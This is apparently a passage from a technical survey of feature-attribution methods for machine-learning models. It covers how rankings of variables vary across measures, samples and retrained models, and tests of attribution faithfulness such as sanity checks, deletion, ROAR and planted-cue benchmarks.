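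ContextCite, a method from 2024, takes this approach with the sentences of a prompt. It uses regression that sets most coefficients to zero, so it can work with far fewer runs than there are sentences if only a few sentences matter. A high score means that a sentence made the answer more likely, but the sentence may still be wrong, or the model may have misread it.

As in the toy model, a single score per word hides interactions. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, explain a model that correctly classifies "That was not bad" as positive. LRP gives high scores to both "not" and "bad", but each word has little effect when the other is absent. The researchers therefore score the combination as well, using the formula:

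score of (A and B) = score of A + score of B − score of the pair

If the score is the fall in output after removal, and the output is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, then removing either word or both lowers the output by 1, and the combination gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each word independently added 0.5, the combination would get 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs. SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, assume that only a small number of combinations have large effects. SPEX uses ideas from signal processing and error-correcting codes to choose which sets of words to remove, so it can find the large effects in relatively few runs. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the model's outputs on partly masked texts and extracts the combinations from them. Both can miss effects that are spread thinly over many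 combinations.

### Access to the model

| Method | Computation for one explanation | Needs the model's weights or internal values? |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion or leave-one-out | One run per unit, plus one | No |
| Linear fit to random removals | As many runs as the analyst chooses | No |
| Sobol indices of regions | N(p + 2) runs for p regions | No |
| Gradient or Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward pass | Yes |
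| Smoothed gradients | One forward and one backward pass per noisy copy | Yes |
| LRP or AttnLRP | One forward pass and one modified backward pass | Yes |
| Attention weights | One forward pass | Yes |

Companies that offer a language model only through an online service usually keep its weights private, so outside analysts are limited to the methods that remove parts of the input. These work best when the service returns the probability of each token. If it returns only text, the analyst has to run the original prompt and every altered version several times and count how often the original answer appears. With 20 repetitions, leave-one-out on a prompt of 50 sentences takes 1,020 runs, and the estimated frequency of an answer that appears half the time has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

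## Ranking variables and testing whether the order holds

Many readers of a relevance report look at the order of the variables and skip the numbers. That order depends heavily on the measure, even for a model as simple as f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3. The table lists the scores calculated so far for this model.

| Score | Covers | x1 | x2 | x3 | Place of x1, by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | All cases | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | First |
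| Mean absolute SHAP value | All cases | 1.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | First |
| Total index | All cases | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Last |
| Mean squared derivative | All cases | 4 | 9 | 9 | Last |
| Mean elementary effect (Morris) | All cases | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Last |
| Permutation importance | All cases | 8 | 18 | 18 | Last |
| Refitting importance | All cases | 4 | 9 | 9 | Last |
| Shapley effects | All cases | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Last |
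| SAGE | All cases | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Last |
| Derivative | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 6 | Second |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | First |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 3 | −3 | Last |

All of these calculations are correct. The global scores differ mainly in how much of the interaction's variance of 9 they credit to x2. The first-order index credits none of it, the mean absolute SHAP value credits a quarter, and Shapley effects and SAGE credit half. The total index, refitting and permutation credit all of it, and permutation also doubles every score. The term 2·x1 has a variance of 4, so x1 ranks first whenever x2's credit is below 4.

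Seven of the nine global scores rank x1 last, but five of those seven count the interaction in full for both x2 and x3, so they largely repeat one another. Some of the rankings also depend on small differences. If the interaction's coefficient were 2.5 instead of 3, its variance would be 6.25 and half of that would be about 3.1, so Shapley effects would rank x1 first while the total index would still rank it last.

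Reducing the scores to an order also loses their relative sizes and signs. Refitting and SAGE give the same order, but x2's score is more than twice x1's under refitting and only 12.5% higher under SAGE. With the baseline (0, 0, 1), x2 and x3 have scores of equal size, although one raises the prediction and the other lowers it. An ordered list also cannot show that x2 and x3 matter only together, which means that x2 is of no use once x3 is dropped.

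### Variables recorded twice

Suppose a and b are independent standard normal variables and the model is 3a + 2b. Permutation importance scores a at 18 and b at 8. Suppose the dataset also contains a′, an exact copy of a, as when a bank stores income in both dollars and euros. Ridge regression, which penalises large squared coefficients, would split a's weight equally between the copies, giving 1.5a + 1.5a′ + 2b. The predictions are the same, but the scores are now 4.5, 4.5 and 8, so b ranks first.

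Duplication affects other measures differently. Refitting gives a and a′ scores of zero, as it does for any identical pair. The mean absolute SHAP value is 1.6 for b and 1.2 for each copy, so b ranks first. Shapley effects, before division by the total variance, are 4.5 for each copy and 4 for b, so a still ranks just above b. A third copy would reduce each copy's share to 3 and put a below b here too.

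Scoring a and a′ as one group fixes this. Applying the same shuffle to both columns gives the group a score of 18 and restores the original order. The separate scores of a and a′ add up to only 9, because permutation scores grow with the square of the weight. For Shapley values, the analyst can treat the group as a single player.

Datasets rarely contain exact copies of a variable, but near copies are common. *The Attribution Impossibility* examines a Taiwanese credit-card dataset in which the correlation between bills from six consecutive months can reach 0.95. It suggests looking for groups among variables with correlations above 0.5. Categorical variables cause a similar problem. If software stores occupation as twelve yes-or-no columns, each column may rank low even though occupation as a whole ranks high.

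How the analyst groups variables can affect the ranking, since a group of ten will often outrank a single variable just because it is larger. The analyst should define the groups from subject knowledge and correlations before seeing any scores.

### How often methods disagree

The toy model was built to make measures disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) investigated how often local scores disagree on real data. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such scores at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, 21 had often seen the methods disagree, and 24 said that raw values from different methods were not comparable. The interviewees judged disagreement by whether the methods picked the same top variables, ordered them the same way and gave them the same signs.

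The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k variables. Suppose two methods explain a refused loan with k = 3. One lists income (−), debt (+) and age (+), and the other lists debt (+), income (−) and savings (−).

- Feature agreement is the share of variables on both lists, here 2/3.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position, so it is 0.
- Sign agreement requires the same sign but not the same position, so it is 2/3.
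- Signed rank agreement requires both, so it is 0.

The other two measures apply to any set of variables the user chooses. Rank correlation compares the two orders as a whole, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs of variables that both methods put in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used criminal records of 4,937 defendants with seven variables (the COMPAS dataset), 1,000 German credit applications with twenty variables, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions,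 with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Feature agreement looked better than most other measures on the criminal records, partly because two lists of five variables drawn from the same seven must share at least three. Random lists would share 71% of their variables on average, but their rank agreement would be only 14%. Each measure therefore needs to be compared with the value expected by chance.

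On the criminal records, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Gradients and SmoothGrad both measure slopes, while the other two methods multiply slopes by the variable's value or its distance from a baseline. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things, as in the toy model. It would occur even in a linear model, where gradients rank variables by coefficient and gradient times input ranks them by coefficient times value.

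Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This is persuasive when the methods estimate different quantities, but it does not apply when two estimates of the same Shapley values differ because one used too few samples.

In practice, people often choose an explanation method by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which one they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7%. Common reasons were that a method was newer or had better theory behind it, that its output matched their intuition, or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The paper's most quoted figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no way of resolving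 disagreements, is very imprecise because it represents 12 of the 14 people who said they encountered disagreements in their own work.

Later work has tended to build on this result rather than repeat the measurements. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for example, makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective. This may make the model easier to explain, but it also changes the model. Two methods can also agree on a ranking that doesn't answer the user's question, so it is safer to choose a measure that fits the question than to look for agreement between methods.

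### Different cases, different order

Even after the analyst has chosen a measure, the order can depend on which cases are in the sample. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) trained one model on bicycle-rental data and computed mean absolute SHAP values from 1,000 samples of 50 cases each. Although the model stayed the same, one order appeared in 69% of the samples and another, with "month" and "working day" swapped, in 29%.

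A confidence interval for each score doesn't directly give an interval for its rank. Neuhof and Benjamini get one by comparing the variables in pairs:

1. Score every variable on every held-out case, for instance by its absolute SHAP value.
2. For each pair of variables, take the difference between their scores in each case. Divide the average difference by its standard error, as in an ordinary paired t-test.
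3. Correct for the number of tests. Twelve variables need 132 one-sided tests, and some would look significant by chance. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 132, the next by 131 and so on.
4. For each variable, count how many others score significantly higher and how many score significantly lower. Its best possible rank is one plus the number above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of variables minus the number below it.

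Suppose a model has four variables, and tests show that income scores above age and region, and debt above region, but leave the other comparisons undecided. Income could then rank 1 or 2, debt 1 to 3, age 2 to 4, and region 3 or 4. At the 95% level, these four intervals simultaneously contain the true ranks in at least 95% of samples. The true ranks are those the same model and measure would give with unlimited cases. An analyst who wants the top two variables should keep income, debt and age, since any of them could belong there.

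The number of cases needed depends on the measure as well as the model. In the toy model, the absolute SHAP values of x1 and x2 differ by 0.64 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.67, so the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors with about 26 cases. For Shapley effects, we average 4·x1² and 4.5·x2²·x3² over the cases. The gap is only 0.5 and the standard deviation is 13.9, so it takes nearly 3,000 cases for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

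The intervals are often wider than necessary. In simulations with a 90% coverage target, they contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so they leave some pairs unordered that a sharper method could separate. The coverage guarantee can fail, however, when the scores have extremely long tails. Resampling the cases and recording the spread of ranks is less reliable, because the resulting intervals often missed true ranks in the same simulations. Variables with no influence also make the ranking hard to read. In a dataset with 118 variables, 31 had scores of exactly zero, so each could occupy any of the bottom 31 places.

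Someone who cares about one variable, and chose it before seeing the ranking, can use a narrower interval for its rank. *csranks* (2024), which describes an R package, calls this a marginal confidence set. In its example of countries' mathematics scores, the United Kingdom ranks 13th, but the interval for its true rank runs from 7th to 23rd. Even a marginal interval can be wide in the middle of a list, where many scores are close together.

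### Noise from the calculation itself

Methods that sample coalitions at random, such as KernelSHAP, can rank variables differently when run twice on the same case. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests of whether the order holds. To verify the top variable, they test it against every other variable. They don't need Holm's correction for multiple testing, because every comparison must succeed. They do need to account for choosing the top variable after seeing the scores. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, they do this by halving the usual error rate in the test against it. If the top variable passes, they test the second against all those below it, and continue down the ranking until a variable fails. A separate test checks whether the top k variables are the right ones, whatever their order.

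The tests often verify very little of the ranking. In an experiment with a neural network trained on the German credit data, the researchers set the tests' error rate at 5% and could not confirm even the top variable for over a quarter of the applicants they examined. Their tests still tended to confirm more places than Neuhof and Benjamini's approach, which has to control error across the whole ranking. Across five datasets, the share of runs in which the tests verified a wrong order or set never exceeded the chosen error rate, even though the theory assumes independent scores and KernelSHAP's scores are slightly correlated.

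More computation can reduce this noise. The number of samples needed per variable to separate two scores is roughly:

n = (1.96 / gap)² · (σ_i² + σ_j²)

Here σ_i and σ_j are the standard deviations of the variables' sampled contributions. If both are 0.2 and the scores differ by 0.02, each variable needs about 770 samples. If the scores differ by 0.01, each needs about 3,070, and if the true scores are equal, no finite number of samples is enough.

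Adding samples and retesting until the test succeeds makes a lucky success more likely. Goldwasser and Hooker give two algorithms that avoid this problem. One uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst checks the results. The other discards the samples for an undecided pair and draws new ones, so most of its sampling goes to variables with close scores near the top of the ranking. In one example from census data, marital status led by so much that the initial 100 samples were enough.

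### Training the model again

With enough cases and enough computation, the order for one trained model is settled. Training the model again may produce another order. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers from May 2026, argues that this is unavoidable when variables are correlated. It considers three properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: if a model gives income a higher score than debt, the ranking puts income above debt.
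- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair.

Suppose one training run produces a model in which income has a higher relevance score than debt, and another produces a model in which debt has the higher score. A complete ranking must put one variable first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, so it isn't faithful to that model. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

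The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the premise that training can produce both models. Correlation makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. In loan data from Lending Club, the preprint found three pairs of variables with correlations from 0.50 to 0.86. One variable in each pair was clearly more important, and no pair changed order. Not everyone needs a stable ranking. A lender explaining a refusal has to describe the model that refused the loan, even if another training run would have relied on something else. An unstable ranking is a bigger problem for a scientist who wants to know which variables matter in the population.

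The preprint's numerical bounds rest on much stronger assumptions than its impossibility theorem. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, the researchers derive that the favoured member of a correlated pair scores 1/(1 − ρ²) times as high as the other, where ρ is their correlation. This assumes that a variable's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that the splits follow a simple formula. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.3. In the researchers' experiments, the ratio of split counts was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They verified the proofs with the proof assistant Lean, but this shows only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

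The researchers also surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each with different random seeds and compared the mean absolute SHAP values. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5 had its usual order reversed in more than 10% of the models. The preprint's introduction describes this as the "most important feature" changing, but the survey counted a dataset even if the only unstable pair was far down the ranking. Datasets with more variables also have more pairs that can meet the criterion. The share of datasets that met it was 35% among those with fewer than 20 variables and 93% among those with 20 to 99.

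In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98 and were ranked in opposite orders in 48% of comparisons between models. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order changed only 2% of the time because their importance differs more. Part of the instability came from using different test cases for each model. When every model used the same test cases, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

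These changes can alter the reason given for an individual decision. The researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43% of the refused applicants, the main reason for refusal would have depended on which model the lender used. The data were artificial, so this percentage is weak evidence about actual lenders.

To detect unstable pairs, the preprint recommends training several models, averaging the difference between the two variables' scores, and dividing that average by its standard error. It treats a result above 1.96 as a sign that the order is stable. This confuses how certain the average order is with how often single models follow it. With M models and a result of Z, the preprint's own formula estimates the chance that a single model reverses the average order as Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the standard normal distribution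 function. At Z = 1.96, this chance is 19% with five models and 35% with 25. Training more models makes the average order more certain but doesn't make any single model more likely to follow it. It is therefore better to report both the test result and how often the order reverses.

### All models that predict about as well

Retraining produces only the models that one procedure finds. Fisher and colleagues propose considering every model in a chosen class that predicts nearly as well as the best one. Their measure, model class reliance, is the range from a variable's lowest to its highest importance among those models.

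In the example with the duplicated variable, every model of the form w·a + (3 − w)·a′ + 2b makes the same predictions. If we allow weights w from 0 to 3, the permutation score of a ranges from 0 to 18, and so does that of a′. The score of b is 8 in all of these models. So b matters to every model, but whether a outranks b depends on which model we choose.

With less than perfect correlation, the answer depends on how much extra error counts as "nearly as well". Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise with variance 1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 but adds no information beyond it. The best model gives x1 a permutation score of 2 and x2 a score of 0. The model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 has only 5% more error, but its scores are 0.55 and 0.45. With a tolerance of 5% more error than the best model, x1 ranks first in every linear model allowed, but with a tolerance of 6%, x2 ranks first in some.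 The analyst should therefore fix the tolerance beforehand and report what happens at other values.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study how much models that predict reoffending rely on race and sex. Officials there used COMPAS, a proprietary risk score whose formula outsiders can't inspect. If such a model belongs to the class being studied and predicts about as well as the others, its reliance on race and sex must lie within the range the method computes. It is hard to check whether a secret formula belongs to the class, so the range is useful evidence but can't settle whether a particular proprietary model relies on race or sex.

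A range shows the extremes but not whether they are typical. In 2023, Donnelly and co-authors proposed the Rashomon importance distribution, which shows how a variable's importance is distributed among the good models. The proportions depend on how one counts models, since a class may contain many near copies of one solution. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, note that researchers have estimated such distributions over a whole class only for simple models.

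### Average the scores or average the models

A more practical remedy is to train several models, then either average their relevance scores or average their predictions and score the combined model. The two methods can give opposite rankings.

Averaging two models' scores can rank variables differently from scoring the average of their predictions. Suppose the models are 3a + 2b and 3a′ + 2b, where a′ is again a copy of a. Their permutation scores for a are 18 and 0, so a averages 9, as does a′. Both models give b a score of 8, so b ranks last. Averaging the predictions gives 1.5a + 1.5a′ + 2b, in which a and a′ score 4.5 each and b scores 8, so b ranks first. Scoring a and a′ as a group removes the conflict, because the pair scores 18 under both methods.

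*The Attribution Impossibility* favours averaging scores across models. Interchangeable variables then approach a tie, which makes the ranking more stable but less complete. According to the preprint's summary, averaging 25 models reduces reversals to below 1%, and this held in its synthetic data. For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, however, averages of 25 models still gave opposite orders 30% of the time. The reported rate of zero for 50 models is weak evidence of stability, since the experiment had only 50 models to draw from.

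Paillard and colleagues favour averaging predictions when the aim is to learn about the process behind the data. They show that the error in estimating a model's best possible accuracy has two main parts. One comes from having a limited number of test cases and shrinks as cases are added. The other is the model's excess risk, or how much worse it predicts than the best possible model. Averaging predictions reduces excess risk for common error measures such as squared error, provided the models differ, while averaging scores leaves the average excess risk unchanged. For example, if ten models each have an excess squared error of 0.3 from independent mistakes that average out to zero, the combined model has an excess error of 0.03.

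This argument is strongest for flexible models that are still far from optimal. The benefit also varies between importance measures, and real models trained on the same data share some of their mistakes. Neither kind of average describes a single model already in use. An analyst explaining a deployed model should score that model, and can use the retrained ones to show how much the order depends on the training run.

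### From an order to tiers

The tests above suggest a procedure that ranks variables only as far as the evidence allows:

1. Choose the measure from the question, before computing any scores.
2. Put copies and closely related variables into groups, and score each group as one variable.
3. Score held-out cases. If the method relies on random sampling, use enough samples to settle the close contests, or mark them as undecided.
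4. Test every pair across the cases, correct for the number of tests and work out the possible ranks.
5. If the claim goes beyond one trained model, retrain the model 20 times or more on resampled data. Score all the models on the same cases and record how often each pair changes order.
6. Divide the list into tiers only where every variable above the line beats every variable below it. For claims about more than one model, also require the order to hold in most of the retrained models, say 90%.

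Analysts should also decide in advance the smallest difference that matters. With a million cases, nearly any gap becomes statistically significant, even one too small to affect a decision. Conversely, two variables in the same tier may still differ in importance, since sharing a tier means only that the data don't support ranking one above the other.

For the toy model with 500 cases, mean absolute SHAP values would normally put x1 in the top tier and x2 and x3 in the tier below. Permutation importance would put x2 and x3 on top and x1 below. Shapley effects would usually leave all three in one tier, because 500 cases are too few to distinguish an effect of 4 from one of 4.5.

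Tiers can also omit some of what the tests found. In the example with income, debt, age and region, the tests placed income above age and region, and debt above region. All four variables still belong to one tier, because any line dividing the list would separate at least one undecided pair. The tier therefore doesn't show that income clearly outranks region. The possible ranks are more informative here, with income at 1–2, debt at 1–3, age at 2–4 and region at 3–4.

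## Checking scores against known answers

A ranking can be stable across samples and training runs and still misdescribe the model. Because the correct scores are unknown, researchers test the estimates indirectly. They scramble the model's parameters and see whether the scores change, remove high-scoring variables and see whether the output falls, or train a model on data constructed so that they know which variables matter.

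### Scrambling the model

If a score describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for heat maps:

1. Score the pixels of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and score the image again.
3. Work back towards the input, randomising one more layer each time, until the whole network is random.
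4. Compare each new map with the original, using the rank correlation of the pixels or a measure of visual similarity.

In a second test, the analyst shuffles the training labels instead, trains a network until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative ones to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed. The maps from the failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using any model. A developer can't find a fault in a network with a method that produces nearly the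 same map for a random network.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. Every black pixel therefore gets a score of 0 in every network, so the shape of a white digit on a black background, for example, shows up in any map.

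### What passing and failing mean

Later researchers found problems with both outcomes. A method that ignores the model and gives every pixel a random number passes easily, since its two maps have nothing in common. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that uncorrelated noise gets close to the best possible result on the usual measure of visual similarity. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their success in the test.

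A faithful method can also do badly. If the early layers of a network don't respond to the lake in a photograph, no later layer can use the lake, so its pixels should score near zero whether the later layers are trained or random. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy information past a layer. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network and found that its outputs were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a good explanation of it should change only partly.

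The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) attributes some of the failures to the choice of task, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that failing on one combination of network and task doesn't show that a method is generally insensitive to weights. The details of the comparison matter too. Binder and colleagues point out that integrated gradients passes if the analyst keeps the signs of the scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was random.

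One response has been to change the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation so that much of the leftover outline disappears. This makes the maps less misleading but doesn't show that the remaining scores are right.

The test is still useful for catching a method whose scores barely respond to the model. Randomising every layer avoids the objection about untouched early layers. Comparing the method's result with that of pure noise shows that passing the test is only weak evidence in the method's favour.

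### Removing variables in order

The deletion test checks scores against the model's behaviour. The analyst replaces the highest-scoring variable with a reference value, then the next highest, and so on, recording the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the scores. The insertion test works in reverse, starting with every variable at its reference value and restoring the case's own values, highest-scoring first.

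For the toy model at (1, 2, 1), the output is 8 and the Shapley values are (2, 3, 3). If we replace variables with 0 from the highest Shapley value to the lowest, starting with x2, the outputs are 2, 2 and 0, which average 1.33. Removing x2, then x1, then x3 gives 2, 0 and 0, which average 0.67. The second order scores better (lower) because removing x3 after x2 doesn't change the output. Exact Shapley values can never produce this order, because x2 and x3 have equal roles and so get equal scores, which means x1 can't rank between them. A good result on the deletion test therefore shows that the removal order is good, but not that the scores divide the output fairly.

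Redundant inputs cause the same problem for this test as for leave-one-out scores. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when either of two inputs is enough for the prediction, whichever is removed first appears useless in the test.

The most serious problem is that removal, like shuffling, creates unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed, so the original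 network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
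4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
5. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels, and after removing the pixels that an edge detector picks.

They first tried it on artificial data with 16 variables, only four of which were informative. They removed the variables in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. When they didn't retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held until 75% of the variables were gone and only the informative ones remained to be removed.

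On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did far better than random. One squares each gradient before averaging, and the other takes the variance of the gradients instead of their average. Few analysts have the resources to repeat the full experiment, which required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total.

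Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different model. Suppose a forecasting model uses only one of two barometers that always agree. When that barometer is removed, the retrained model uses the other, so accuracy doesn't fall and correct scores look wrong. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR shows more about which features matter in the dataset than about the particular model. In the first section's terms, deletion tests whether the output changes, while ROAR tests whether accuracy falls once the variable is lost.

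Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model isn't the original, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original. This is reasonable, but the result is much harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't fall. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing up to 70% of the pixels picked by integrated gradients had no effect on accuracy for CIFAR10, a collection of small images. Either the scores were poor or the remaining pixels contained the same information.

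ROAR also favours smooth maps. When the same paper smoothed the map of its own method, the method's ROAR result improved to match the best methods tested. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; 2026 workshop version) calls this a persistent "blurriness bias". A likely reason is that removing scattered pixels leaves similar neighbours in place, while removing a solid patch removes those neighbours too. The two successful variants of SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects, so the bias may explain part of their success.

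The replacement value can also reveal the answer, since a bird-shaped grey patch still has the outline of a bird. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists several studies that criticise fixed replacement values, including one that introduced a variant called ROAD ("remove and debias"). The blurriness bias affects ROAD too.

### Small random changes

Infidelity tests scores with small changes to the case, which keeps the inputs closer to familiar ones. The analyst adds random noise to the variables, uses the scores to predict how the output will change, and compares this with the actual change:

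infidelity = E[ ( Σ a_i·e_i − [f(x + e) − f(x)] )² ]

Here a_i is the score of variable i and e_i is the noise added to it. Lower infidelity is better. For the toy model at (1, 2, 0), the actual change is 2·e1 + 6·e3 + 3·e2·e3. The derivatives (2, 0, 6) predict all of it except the last term. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, their infidelity is 9·0.2⁴, or about 0.014. The Shapley values (2, 0, 0) also miss the 6·e3, so their infidelity is about 1.45. They do worse because infidelity with small noise measures how well scores match the model's slopes, which Shapley values don't estimate.

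Averaging over random noise takes many model runs. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster alternative based on the deletion test. The deletion test itself is unsuitable for slopes because it assumes that removing a high-scoring variable lowers the output. Suppose a model outputs 2 times income, and an applicant's income is 1 unit below the average of 0. The correct slope is 2, but replacing her income with the average raises the output from −2 to 0, so the test counts the correct slope as an error.

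Directed Prediction Change corrects this by using the signs of both the score and the change in the variable. Her income went up and its score is positive, so the output should rise, and the test counts a rise in the score's favour. The sign convention matters when implementing the formula. For correct slopes, the product of the two signs and the change in output is positive if we measure the variable's change from old value to new, and negative if we measure it from new to old. The paper treats lower values early in the deletion order as better, which fits the second convention.

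Iselborn and colleagues tested 4,744 configurations of seven methods on credit records and photographs of skin lesions. For linear models, the gradient describes local behaviour exactly, yet the ordinary deletion test ranked it barely above random scores. The directed deletion test ranked it much higher.

The reported speed-up of almost ten times is the ratio of median running times (9.9); the ratio of the means is 8.3. Both ratios come from one network for skin lesions, with 40 model runs for the new measure and 640 for infidelity. The new measure uses no random sampling, so repeating it gives the same result.

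The evidence that Directed Prediction Change measures the same thing as infidelity is less convincing. Without LIME, the rank correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.42 to −0.71 across four models. Perfect agreement would be −1, because low infidelity and high Directed Prediction Change are both good. Among LIME configurations alone, the correlation was −0.83 for one model but +0.70 for another. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to infidelity, arguing that its values were bunched together and that it gave some poor explanations good scores. They may be right, but a disagreement between two measures doesn't show which is at fault. They also concede that the new measure is less accurate for images, partly because it still replaces pixels with average values.

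### Planting the answer

A more direct approach is to train a model whose decisive variable the analyst already knows. This is difficult because a model can use something other than the planted cue. If every photograph of a dog has a beach behind it, a network can learn to identify those photographs from either the dog or the beach. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for overlooking this problem. One of these is *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which pastes objects into scenes.

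Zhou and colleagues prevent it by making everything except the cue useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign each photograph a new label at random.
2. Add a cue, such as a watermark or a blurred area, to every photograph with a positive label.
3. Train a network. The birds no longer predict the label, so a network that ignores the cue can expect to be right only half the time.
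4. Keep the networks with a test accuracy above 95%, which must be using the cue.
5. Compute the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that falls in the area where the cue can appear. It should be close to 100%.

One study trained 100 networks with five kinds of cue, and 70% of the networks passed the accuracy threshold. No method consistently put nearly all its score in the right area. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its score there, but the area covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have got 40%. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence had led to a negative prediction. Most methods also did not put more of their score on the cue as a network came to rely on it during training.

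The 100% standard is strict because the measure ignores signs, so small errors in tens of thousands of other pixels add up instead of cancelling. This might explain some of the shortfall, but probably not the lack of a trend during training.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. Yet articles received only 8.6% of the attention weight, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

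### Cues that nobody is looking for

An analyst often doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class. Networks that assigned less than 10% of them to that class served as clean comparisons.

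Each heat map for the hand X-rays with a tag received a score for its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67 when the network relied on the tag, but still scored 0.46 to 0.56 when it did not. An analyst who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. All the methods did poorly at revealing reliance on a blurred background.

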